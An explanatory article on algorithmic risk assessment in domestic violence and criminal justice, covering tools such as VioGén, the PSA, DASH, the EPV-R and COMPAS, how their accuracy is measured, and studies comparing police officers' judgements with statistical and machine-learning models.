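# Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Domestic Violence and Criminal Justice

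## What risk assessment tools are and how their accuracy is measured

An algorithmic risk assessment tool in criminal justice uses a fixed rule to combine recorded facts or answers to set questions into an estimate of whether a person will be harmed or commit an offence. A victim protection tool rates how likely a person is to be attacked again, and police use the rating to assign protection. An offender tool rates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend or miss a court date.

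When a woman in Spain reports to the police that her husband has beaten her, the officer looks the couple up in VioGén, the national system for tracking violence against women by partners and former partners, and fills in a form of risk indicators, marking each one yes, no or not known. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025) requires that the officer, never the victim, complete the form before the victim leaves the station, even if she decides not to make a formal complaint. The system assigns one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. Each level carries protection measures that officers must apply. They may raise the level if they have seen something the form does not cover, but the rules give them no power to lower it. A report listing every indicator and the resulting level goes to the judge and the prosecutor. By January 2025 the police had made more than 7.1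 million of these assessments.

After police in the United States arrest and jail someone, a judge decides whether to release them until trial and on what conditions. In many US courts, the judge is given a risk score to help with this decision. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, describes one common example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine facts about the person, including their age, whether they had another charge pending, their past convictions and whether they have missed court before. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance of missing a hearing and one for the chance of a new arrest, plus a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest. A locally written table matches the scores to release conditions. The judge also hears the defence and the prosecution, may read the arresting officer's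 report and may hear from the victim. APPR states that the decision always lies with the judge.

The Spanish risk level triggers police action by itself, while the American score is one of several documents.

### Kinds of assessment

The oldest way to assess risk is unaided judgement, in which an officer, psychiatrist or judge forms a view of the case without a set list of things to consider. Structured professional judgement adds a standard checklist, but the assessor still decides the risk level. DASH, a checklist that British police use for domestic abuse, works this way.

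An actuarial tool removes discretion from scoring by using fixed weights, so two people who enter the same answers must get the same score. The PSA is actuarial, and APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) tells courts to score it on the nine factors alone, using the published definitions, and only for adults in jail awaiting the outcome of a case. The Ministerio del Interior calls VioGén semi-actuarial because a formula produces the risk level and a professional may then change it.

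Machine-learning software fits many candidate rules to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error, whereas researchers building an actuarial tool choose the form of the rule in advance, usually a weighted sum. There is very little machine learning in the courts, although public argument about "AI" there tends to assume it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Many of the most disputed tools are simple checklists with points. The PSA's weights appear to come from an ordinary logistic regression (a standard formula for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event), with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, the commercial American tool at the centre of the fairness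 dispute, suggest that it also uses a weighted sum, though its owner publishes little about it. VioGén does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay where its designers set them.

### Burgess and Meehl

The method dates from 1928, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He compared about two dozen facts about each man with whether he had broken parole, then gave each man one point for every fact that put him in a group with a better record than average. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reproduces his table, in which 1.5% of the men with 16 or more points broke parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. Illinois began to use the system in 1932–33 and hired sociologists to run it, but by 1961 only one other state had adopted it, according to *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*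 (Harcourt, 2003). Burgess's facts included the father's nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. A critical history, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026), discusses this work alongside the eugenics of the period.

Burgess also had predictions from three prison psychiatrists. They were slightly better than his point system at identifying the men who would succeed but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of. The psychologist Paul Meehl had made the question of whether experts or formulas predict better famous in 1954, with a book on clinical and statistical prediction. In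 clinical prediction, an expert reaches a conclusion in their head; in statistical prediction, a formula or table produces it mechanically. Meehl gathered about 20 studies that had used both methods on the same task. After a statistical error in one study was corrected, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every study, although the experts often had more information. Most later comparisons have had similar results.

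### Where scores enter, and who pays for a mistake

Officials can use risk scores at several points in a criminal case. After a call-out, police use them to decide how closely to protect a victim. Courts consider them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and whether to sentence an offender to prison or to a punishment in the community. Prison and probation staff use them to choose programmes and to decide how intensively to supervise someone, as the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) describes. Parole boards use them to decide whom to release early, as Illinois's did.

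A false negative is a case that the tool did not rate high risk but in which the harm then happens. The victim bears the consequences of this error. In domestic violence cases, the police usually know her name already because she came to them, whereas at a bail or parole hearing the future victim may be a stranger nobody could have identified. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts a case in which a woman asked the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, for a protection order against her husband. The algorithm gave a low risk rating, and the officers recorded an even lower one without making further enquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her adequately.

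A false positive is a case that the tool rated high risk but in which the predicted offence would not have happened. At bail, sentencing or parole, it harms a defendant or prisoner, who loses weeks or years of liberty over an offence he would not have committed. After a domestic violence report, it harms the suspect, through restrictions and police checks, and also other women, because officers guarding one house cannot guard another. False positives are harder to see than attacks that follow a low rating, because a man in jail cannot show that he would not have offended.

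### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 reports of domestic violence. In 100 of them, the victim is attacked again within the period the tool covers. That share, 10%, is the base rate. The tool flags 200 cases as high risk, and in 60 of those the victim is attacked again. The other figures in this example are calculated from these numbers.

| | Repeat attack | No repeat attack | Total |
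|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the tool missed, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flagged, which is 140 of 900, or 15.6%. Of the 200 cases it flagged, 60 were flagged correctly, or 30%. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that it rated correctly, which is 820 of 1,000, or 82%.

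People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the two differ widely here. The 140 false alarms are 15.6% of the 900 harmless cases but 70% of the 200 flagged cases. Harmless cases are so numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real attacks. The gap grows as attacks become rarer. With the same false positive and false negative rates and a base rate of 5% instead of 10%, only about 17% of flags would be right.

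Overall accuracy is the most misleading measure here. A police force that never flagged anyone would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90%, compared with 82% for the tool, but it would protect no one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn of the same problem in predicting reoffending. The 82% figure also doesn't show that the tool separates higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. Of the women it flagged, 30% were attacked again, compared with 5% of the rest. Its 200 flags caught 60 attacks, while 200 random flags would have caught about 20.

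In 1955, Schuessler wrote that it was almost axiomatic that a parole table should make fewer errors than a blanket prediction from the overall rate. Burgess's table covers 1,000 men, about 285 of whom broke parole, so predicting success for everyone gives about 285 errors. Predicting failure for the two lowest-scoring groups, where most men did fail, and success for the rest gives about 243. That is an improvement of 15%, even on the same men Burgess used to build the table. A later check of 22 published tables found an average improvement of 16%. The gains were small because most parole candidates fell into score bands with violation rates close to the average, where using a table doesn't change the prediction.

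### AUC, calibration and cut-offs

All the figures for the invented tool depend on the cut-off its users choose for "high risk". Suppose the tool gives each case a score and the police try a stricter cut-off and a looser one.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Attacks caught | False negative rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 25 | 75% | 2.8% | 50% | 90% |
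| Original | 200 | 60 | 40% | 15.6% | 30% | 82% |
| Loose | 400 | 80 | 20% | 35.6% | 20% | 66% |

The tool is the same in every row. Catching more attacks also produces more false alarms, and overall accuracy is highest in the row where the tool misses three out of four attacks.

Researchers therefore want a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, and the usual one is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a repeat attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one case with a repeat attack and one without. If the three cut-offs divide the cases into four bands and a tie counts as half, the tool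 ranks the equivalent of 70,000 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.78.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks cases by risk. Calibration measures whether the tool's probabilities match how often the event occurs: among cases given a 30% risk, about 30% should have the event. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated tool would make them all too low but leave its AUC unchanged. A judge who reads "30%" on a report needs the tool to be calibrated, because the ranking alone doesn't show how likely the event is.

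A tool can go out of date even if nobody changes it, because the people it assesses and the conditions they live in change. The Illinois parole board used a table drawn up in 1938 from men released between 1925 and 1935. When the sociologist Michael Hakeem compared it with the record of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates had dropped in many score bands, and the table overstated the risk by about 13% on average. Another sociologist, Lloyd Ohlin, found the same drift among some 8,000 later parolees and devised a yearly correction from the first-year results of recent releases. Calibration is easy to check, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of current tools publish it.

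Even for a perfectly calibrated tool, the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, which statistics can't determine. Suppose that missing an attack is *k* times as bad as flagging a harmless case, and that protection works when police give it. Flagging a case with risk *p* is then worthwhile when *k* × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/(*k* + 1). Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should flag only cases above 50%, while someone who thinks a missed attack is nine times worse should flag every case above 10%. Judges also weigh these errors differently, though without a formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as accepting more needless detention to avoid releasing someone who offends, and more lenient judges as accepting more offending to avoid needless detention.

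The share of cases that VioGén flags depends heavily on which risk levels count as a warning. On 31 October 2025 the system held 104,770 active cases, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). Police rated 89,006 of them low risk, 14,753 medium, 988 high and 23 extreme. Officers reassess these levels at fixed intervals, so the figures do not show how the same women scored on the day they first reported. If only high and extreme count as a warning, the system flags 1% of its active cases, and if medium also counts, it flags 15%. A false negative rate for VioGén therefore means little unless it is reported with the cutoff used.

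## How the tools turn answers and records into a score

Each tool consists of a form, a way of weighing the answers and one or more cut-offs. The tools differ in who fills in the form and in whether an outsider can check the arithmetic.

### VioGén and its 2025 overhaul

Spanish police use two VioGén forms. They fill in the VPR when a woman reports violence, and again if she makes a new complaint or the man breaches a court order. They use the VPER to follow a case in which nothing new has happened. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) tells officers to check the woman's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the suspect, and to mark as few indicators as possible "not known". Officers can redo the first assessment for up to 72 hours before sending the file to court, and only the last version counts.

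The version of the first form in use before 2025 had 35 indicators, including whether the man had used a weapon, whether he had shown controlling behaviour and whether there were money problems. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), carried out without access to the code or the data, describes a rather simple system that gives the answers different weights. San Martín Segura (2023), in *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género*, argues that the authorities have published too little about how they built the model for outsiders to judge how sound it is. Outsiders therefore can't work out a woman's VioGén level by hand from her answers.

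The consequences of each level are public. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main measures added | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A 24-hour police number, safety advice and regular contact; officers ask a suspect with a gun licence to hand over his weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview in person; occasional random patrols at home, at work and at the children's school; escorts to court where there may be danger | Within 30 days |
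| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag; talk of moving the woman if police can't find him | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Police protection increases most between the high and extreme risk levels, because at extreme risk an officer must stay with the woman until the man is no longer an imminent threat.

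The software also checks for combinations of indicators associated with very serious or lethal violence. When it finds one in a case rated medium or above, it labels the case "of special relevance" and adds a notice to the police file recommending that the court order an expert forensic assessment. A similar notice covers children who may be in danger. The Ministry's instruction does not list the combinations.

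The new protocol and its software, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Until then there were five risk levels, and Ministerio de Igualdad documents list the lowest as "no apreciado", meaning that the assessment had detected no risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that dozens of women rated at no risk or low risk were later murdered. The Ministerio del Interior dropped the lowest level because its name didn't fit the serious attacks that some women rated at that level went on to suffer. The ministry also explains that "no apreciado" referred to the risk in the general population, whereas "low" now refers to the risk to an average known victim. The police still divide the low level in two according to whether court measures are in force.

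Removing a label changes what police tell a woman about her danger, but it doesn't make the software better at distinguishing dangerous cases from the rest. Officials expect the extra information that officers must now enter to improve this. The overhaul also made it harder to close a case. Police must now keep a case under supervision for at least three months before they stop following it if it reached medium risk or above in the past three months or special relevance in the past year, or if the woman made two further complaints within six months of the first. On 31 October 2025, 6,291 cases were under this supervision, according to the Ministerio del Interior.

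### DASH and DARA

In 2009 police in England and Wales began to use DASH, short for Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-based violence. The officer who attends the incident asks the victim 27 yes-or-no questions, including whether she is frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse, whether her partner has tried to strangle her and whether there is conflict over contact with children. The officer then grades the risk as standard, medium or high by judging the answers together with everything else known about the case. No points are added up, so two officers given identical answers can reach different grades. A high grade means that serious harm could happen at any time, and it normally leads to a meeting where police, health, housing and specialist services share what they know and agree on a safety plan. Charities and other agencies use a 24-question version, and many areas treat 14 yes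 answers as enough for a referral to that meeting, though a professional can refer a victim with fewer.

Critics faulted DASH partly because officers could tick a question about control without learning whether the behaviour was a single quarrel or part of the woman's daily life. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, worked with academics to develop a replacement for first responders to use, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA). DARA has fewer questions, puts more weight on coercive control (a pattern of domination through threats, isolation and surveillance) and asks how often each behaviour happens. Forces began to adopt it in 2022. It gives officers better information, but they still choose the grade themselves.

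### ODARA and the Danger Assessment

The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, or ODARA, requires no judgement in the last step. Its designers followed 589 men through Ontario police records to see who assaulted a partner again, and kept the 13 facts that best distinguished repeat offenders from the rest. An officer gives one point for each fact that is present. Several concern the man's record, such as an earlier domestic incident, a custodial sentence of at least 30 days or a breach of release conditions. Others concern the latest assault, such as whether he threatened to kill the victim or confined her, and her situation, such as whether she has a child from an earlier relationship. The total places the man in one of seven bands. About 5% of the men with no points assaulted a partner again over roughly five years, compared with about 70% of those with seven or more. Unlike VioGén,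 ODARA does not attach protection measures to its bands, so each police force or court decides what to do at each score.

The Danger Assessment, by the American nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell, estimates the risk that a man will kill his partner. The woman completes it, usually with a nurse or advocate. She first marks every assault of the past year on a calendar, to help her remember how often they happened, and then answers 20 questions. In the original version, each yes scored one point. The current version gives five points if he owns a gun and four if she has left him in the past year after living with him. A score below 8 means "variable danger", and 18 or more means "extreme danger".

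A gun item that carries five points suits the United States better than Spain. Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010) say in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja —Revisada—* that they built a new scale because weapon use and family life differ between Europe and North America.

### A case scored with the EPV-R

Police in the Basque Country use the EPV-R scale instead of VioGén. Officers interview the victim and the suspect and answer 20 items, each worth one, two or three points. The designers published all the weights, so anyone can score a case.

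In an invented case, a woman tells the police that she left her husband two months ago and that he has messaged her day and night ever since. He has hit her, once in front of their daughter. He controlled whom she saw, becomes aggressive when he drinks, humiliates her without remorse and says that she provokes him. Last year she tried to withdraw a complaint because she was afraid of him. The officer answers no to the remaining questions.

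| Item | Points for yes | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Either person is of foreign origin | 1 | No | 0 |
| 2. Recent or pending separation | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 3. Recent harassment or breach of a restraining order | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 4. Physical violence that could cause injury | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 5. Violence in front of children or relatives | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 6. More frequent and more serious incidents in the past month | 3 | No | 0 |
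| 7. Serious threats or death threats in the past month | 3 | No | 0 |
| 8. Threats with a weapon or dangerous object | 3 | No | 0 |
| 9. Clear intention to cause serious injury | 3 | No | 0 |
| 10. Sexual assault within the relationship | 2 | No | 0 |
| 11. Intense jealousy or controlling behaviour | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 12. Violence towards an earlier partner | 2 | No | 0 |
| 13. Violence towards other people | 3 | No | 0 |
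| 14. Alcohol or drug abuse | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 15. Mental illness and abandoned treatment | 1 | No | 0 |
| 16. Cruelty, contempt and lack of remorse | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 17. Excuses for the violence | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 18. Victim feared for her life in the past month | 3 | No | 0 |
| 19. Victim tried to withdraw a complaint or go back on leaving | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 20. Victim is ill, isolated or dependent | 2 | No | 0 |
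| **Total** | **48** | | **22** |

On the published scale, 0 to 9 points is low risk, 10 to 23 moderate and 24 or more high, so this case is moderate. If the woman says she did fear for her life last month, item 18 adds three points and raises the case to 25, which is high risk, even though nothing the man did has changed. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that the police now use four levels, with cutoffs at about 10, 18 and 24 points. On that scale, the same answer moves the case from the second-highest level to the highest.

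In this case "not known" has the same effect as yes, because the designers estimate missing answers from the ones the officer has. This woman scored 15 points on the eleven items worth three points each. If one of those eleven is missing, the published table raises the 15 to 18, so the total again comes to 25. An officer who never raised the question would report a higher risk than one who asked and was told no. The scale is invalid only if officers answer fewer than 12 of the 20 items or fewer than six of the eleven most heavily weighted ones.

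Officers also have to use judgment in their answers, even though the weights are fixed. When two officers independently scored the same 72 cases, the correlation between their totals was 0.73, which is good but far from the identical scores that "actuarial" might suggest. Even the item on foreign origin can be interpreted in different ways. The official user guide, as translated in *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022), counts anyone who comes from a foreign country or holds its nationality. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector in the Basque police, told AlgorithmWatch that the item covers only people from a non-Western culture, so a French husband would not count. There appears to be no list of countries. The item adds only one point, but that can move a case from 9 points to 10 and out of the lowest level.

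After the total is calculated, the police assign protection according to the risk level. The rules on raising the level and informing the judge are the same as VioGén's.

### Where the EPV-R's weights come from

The scale's construction does not fully support the word "prediction" in its name. The designers began with 1,081 men whom women had reported to the Basque police. They classed 269 as "severe" because the man had killed or tried to kill his partner, used a weapon or dangerous object, or caused injuries, and the other 812 as "less severe". From a 58-item interview, they kept the 20 items that best distinguished the two groups. The scale therefore separates men by the violence they had already committed when the police met them. The designers did not follow the women to see who was attacked again. The scale is also partly circular, since armed attacks help to define the severe group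 and armed threats are one of the items.

In the first version, the EPV, every item counted for one point. For the 2010 revision, the designers took 450 complete forms from 2008, leaving out 1,412 with missing answers, and measured how strongly each item correlated with the total of the other items. The eleven items with the strongest correlations received three points each, the next six received two, and the last three received one. This method gives more points to items that tend to appear with the others, whether or not they tend to precede an attack. Foreign origin had a correlation of zero with the rest of the scale, and recent separation had 0.03. The designers kept both, at one point each, because they thought the 20 items made psychological sense as a set.

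Valdivia and colleagues examined how many severe cases the tool misses, using the original scale of 0 to 20, on which 10 points marked high risk. At that cut-off, the tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, a false negative rate of 52%. It also flagged about 151 of the 812 less severe cases, or 19%. The table compares that cut-off with two others.

| Cut-off on the original scale | Severe cases flagged | Less severe cases flagged |
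|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 (official) | 48% | 19% |
| 12 | 29% | 6% |

The overall accuracy at the official cut-off was 73%. Calling all 1,081 men less severe would have given 75%.

Valdivia and colleagues argue that a missed severe case is much worse than a false alarm, so the designers were wrong to aim for a "reasonable equilibrium" between the two. Their summary that half of the high-risk cases came out as low risk is too strong, because the old scale rated men with 5 to 9 points as moderate, and an unknown number of the 140 missed cases were therefore not in the lowest band. The figures also describe the unweighted scale, not the weighted EPV-R, and the revision paper doesn't report the EPV-R's error rates at 24 points. The best evidence on the revised version comes from Chihuahua in Mexico, where Flores Olivares found that a cut-off of 21 identified 70% of severe cases and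 wrongly flagged 13% of the others. Both the Chihuahua and Basque figures concern the severity of violence, not later attacks.

The judge on the team, Julián García Marcos, described a 2018 case that shows the limits of a fixed list. A woman's former husband watched her home and rang her entryphone at night, and she and her daughter suffered psychologically. He had made no death threats and she didn't fear that he would kill her, so the tool rated the risk low. García Marcos thought it was high and granted a protection order. The scale has an item for harassment, but the user guide's examples are threatening calls, repeated messages and pressure through the children. Even answering yes to that item adds only two points, and a case needs ten to leave the lowest level.

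### A case scored with the PSA

Court staff fill in the Public Safety Assessment from records, without interviewing the defendant or the victim. Its designers, working for an American philanthropic foundation, chose nine factors using a database of about 750,000 cases. APPR publishes the weights, and the same fact can count differently in each of the three calculations.

| Factor | Missing a hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
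|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at the time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony conviction | (included above) | 1 | (included above) |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
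| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

A misdemeanour is a less serious offence than a felony. Staff then convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. For missing a hearing, a total of 0 becomes 1; 1 becomes 2; 2 becomes 3; 3 or 4 becomes 4; 5 or 6 becomes 5; and 7 becomes 6. For a new arrest, a total of 0 becomes 1; 1 or 2 becomes 2; 3 or 4 becomes 3; 5 or 6 becomes 4; 7 or 8 becomes 5; and anything higher becomes 6. The flag for new violence appears at four points or more.

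Suppose police arrest a 27-year-old man for punching his girlfriend. He has one earlier conviction, for misdemeanour shoplifting, and he missed one hearing last year. He has never been to jail and has no other charge pending.

- For missing a hearing, he gets one point for the conviction and two for last year's hearing. The total is 3, which becomes a score of 4.
- For a new arrest, he gets one point for the misdemeanour and one for the missed hearing. The total is 2, which becomes a score of 2.
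- For new violence, he gets two points for the violent charge and one for the conviction. The total is 3, one short of the flag.

Now suppose that he was already awaiting trial for a second shoplifting charge when he punched her. His total for missing a hearing rises to 4, but the score stays at 4 because totals of 3 and 4 share a score. His total for a new arrest rises to 5, which raises the score from 2 to 4. His violence total reaches 4, so he is now flagged for violence because of a shoplifting charge that no court has decided. The local table that matches scores to release conditions may now recommend much stricter ones.

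The two worked cases involve similar events, but the scores depend on different information. The EPV-R score that the police use is based on how the man treats this woman, and his criminal record hardly matters. The judge's PSA score is based on his record, and the violent charge is the only part of what happened between the couple that affects it. Threatening to kill her every day for a month would add no points. The PSA's violence flag also refers to any new violent arrest, so it doesn't specifically measure the danger to her.

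### COMPAS and OASys

COMPAS belongs to the American company Equivant, formerly Northpointe. The questionnaire that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 had 137 items. Staff answer some from criminal records and ask the defendant others, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends have been arrested. Most items feed separate scales on needs such as housing or drug treatment, and the risk scales use only some of the items.

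The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities. The score falls with current age and age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, a history of breaking rules under supervision, and problems with work and education. The guide does not give the weights, so nobody can calculate a COMPAS defendant's score in the way the table above shows for the man with the shoplifting conviction. Such formulas do not have to be secret. The one for OxRec, a calculator that researchers at Oxford built from Swedish prison records, is public.

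COMPAS converts the raw sum into a decile by comparing it with the scores of a reference group, such as a sample of American prisoners and probationers. A score of 1 puts the defendant in the lowest tenth of that group and a score of 10 in the highest. Equivant labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile is a rank, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The same raw sum can also produce a different decile with a different reference group. Each court, jail or probation service decides for itself how to use the levels.

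Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines a formula with a professional's decision. A probation officer interviews the offender and reads the case file, then scores areas of life such as accommodation, work, relationships, drugs, alcohol and attitudes to crime. The system combines these scores with the person's age, sex and criminal record to calculate the percentage chance of reoffending within one and two years. One of its measures, the OASys Violence Predictor, rates a two-year chance below 30% as low, 30% to 59% as medium, 60% to 79% as high and 80% or more as very high.

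The officer also rates the risk of serious harm, meaning an event that would be life-threatening or traumatic and hard to recover from. This separate rating also has four levels, but it is based on the officer's judgement, not a formula. A habitual shoplifter may have a very high chance of reoffending and a low risk of serious harm, while a man with a single conviction for nearly killing his wife may have a low percentage and a high harm rating. The harm rating largely determines how closely probation staff supervise him after release, so the officer's judgement is the part of OASys that matters most for his victim.

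## How well police predict repeat domestic abuse

Under DASH, the officer chooses the risk grade (standard, medium or high), so each grade is a prediction that researchers can check. They take old cases and compare the grade with what the police recorded about the same victim over the following year. British police forces had used DASH for about ten years before anyone published such a test on tens of thousands of cases.

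### Two large tests of DASH

For *Dashing Hopes?* (2019), Turner, Medina and Brown used the files of a large metropolitan police force that they had agreed not to name. The force dealt with about 350,000 domestic incidents between 2011 and 2016. For each pair of victim and abuser, the researchers kept only the first incident that followed at least two years with none on file. They then dropped almost a fifth of the remaining cases because every answer on the risk assessment form was "not known". That left 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners and 19,510 involving relatives and others. The figures below are for partners and former partners, and the results for the other group were similar.

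The outcome was serious harm within 365 days, meaning a new violent or sexual crime against the same victim that was at least as severe, on an official scale, as an assault causing injury. Of all victims, 5.6% suffered serious harm. Officers had graded only 5.7% of the seriously harmed victims high risk, compared with 3.5% of the other victims. They had graded 67% of the seriously harmed victims standard, the lowest level. Based on these figures, about 8.6% of high-risk victims suffered serious harm in the following year, compared with 4.9% of standard-risk victims. The AUC of the officers' grades was 0.544.

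The researchers then tested whether officers were misjudging good information or working from poor information. They fitted a logistic regression to the 27 answers and tested it on other cases. The AUC rose only to 0.596. If the regression had flagged as many victims as the officers did, it would have found about 40 more of the roughly 1,800 a year who go on to suffer serious harm in that force's area. The researchers repeated this with 24 definitions of the outcome, varying the severity, the time limit and whether a new victim counted. For partners, the regression's AUC never rose above 0.635.

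No single answer was more than weakly linked to later harm. Officers' grades mostly followed how frightened the victim was and whether she said the abuse was getting worse, but neither predicted harm well. The man's criminal record and his problems with drink, drugs or mental health were slightly better predictors. After the formula accounted for the other answers, victims who reported conflict over child contact, or threats to hurt the children, were less likely to suffer recorded serious harm. Officers who treat every yes as a reason for a higher grade will therefore misgrade such cases.

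The other large test used data from Greater Manchester Police. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (2020; journal version 2021), Grogger, Gupta and colleagues studied 165,064 calls between 2014 and 2018 involving men and women who were current or former partners. They included every call a couple made, and their outcome was any police report, within a year, of violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people. The base rate was 11.8%, about twice that in the earlier study, because repeat callers are at higher risk and police reports are more common than charges.

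Grogger's team set aside a test sample of 16,203 calls, of which 1,917 led to serious repeat violence. Officers had graded only 215 of those 1,917 as high risk, missing 88.8%. They also gave a high grade to 1,165 calls that were not followed by such violence. About 16% of their high grades were right, compared with about 12% if they had assigned them at random. The AUC was 0.515. This is lower than Turner's 0.544 partly because Grogger's team merged the standard and medium grades, which discarded any information in the officers' choice between them. Effective protection would also make some correct high grades look like false alarms, a problem large enough to need its own section.

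Forces also disagree about what counts as high risk. Grogger and colleagues cite a 2014 police inspectorate report with figures for 28 forces. Ten of them graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases high risk, while three graded more than 80% that way.

### The same calls, sorted by a random forest

Grogger's team wanted to know whether a computer could do better with the same information, and whether other information would help more. They built their models on a random 90% of the couples and tested them on the other 10%. They kept all of a couple's calls in the same group, so no couple was used for both building and testing.

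Their main method was the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts calls by a series of tests, such as whether the abuser has hurt anyone else, until it predicts serious repeat violence or none. A single tree is unreliable because a few unusual cases can change its shape, so the software builds each tree from a different random draw of calls and a random selection of the predictors, and the trees vote on each call.

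By default, a random forest gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. Because 88% of calls led to no serious violence, the forest then almost always predicts that there will be none. The forest built on DASH answers flagged only 10 of the 16,203 test calls, so it had no practical use despite being 88% accurate.

The researchers therefore trained each tree on fewer of the harmless calls, so that serious cases made up a larger share of its data and the trees predicted them more often. They adjusted that share until the forest produced roughly 5, 10 or 15 false alarms for each serious case it missed, depending on how many times worse they assumed a missed case to be than a false alarm. They did not argue that any of these ratios was the right one.

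They ran the forest on three sets of information. The first was the officer's grade and the DASH answers, including a 28th question that Manchester adds. The second was 20 facts from police records, nearly all counts of calls and crimes involving the man, the woman or the couple over the previous two years. The third combined the two.

| Basis of the prediction | Missed case counts as | Calls flagged | Serious cases missed | Flags that were right | AUC |
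|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grade | – | 9% | 89% | 16% | 0.515 |
| DASH answers | 5 false alarms | 35% | 50% | 17% | 0.611 |
| DASH answers | 10 | 50% | 33% | 16% | 0.611 |
| DASH answers | 15 | 55% | 29% | 15% | 0.614 |
| Police records | 5 | 33% | 44% | 20% | 0.677 |
| Police records | 10 | 45% | 31% | 18% | 0.665 |
| Police records | 15 | 52% | 24% | 17% | 0.648 |
| Both | 10 | 44% | 29% | 19% | 0.696 |

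The drop in missed cases, from 89% to between 24% and 50%, exaggerates how much better the forests predicted than the officers did, because the forests flagged four to six times as many calls. Flagging half of all calls at random would also cut missed cases to 50%.

The researchers made a fairer comparison by holding the number of flags roughly constant. Officers gave 1,380 high grades and identified 215 of the 1,917 serious cases. The forest using DASH answers did slightly better, identifying 243 with 1,040 flags. The forest using police records identified 456, more than twice as many as the officers, with 1,388 flags, about a third of which were correct. Adding the DASH answers to the records did not improve the results at this number of flags. Even the better forests missed about three-quarters of the serious cases.

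The gain came from the records much more than from machine learning. An ordinary logistic regression on the same records had an AUC of 0.684 at the 10-to-1 setting, slightly above the forest's 0.665. Turner's team had also found that more complex methods did no better than logistic regression on the DASH answers.

### Why the records did better

Past calls predict future ones well. In Manchester, serious repeat violence followed 6.7% of couples' first calls, 10.7% of their second calls and 28.8% of calls from the eighth onwards. Officers using DASH ask the victim whether the abuse is happening more often, whereas the police database holds the number of calls.

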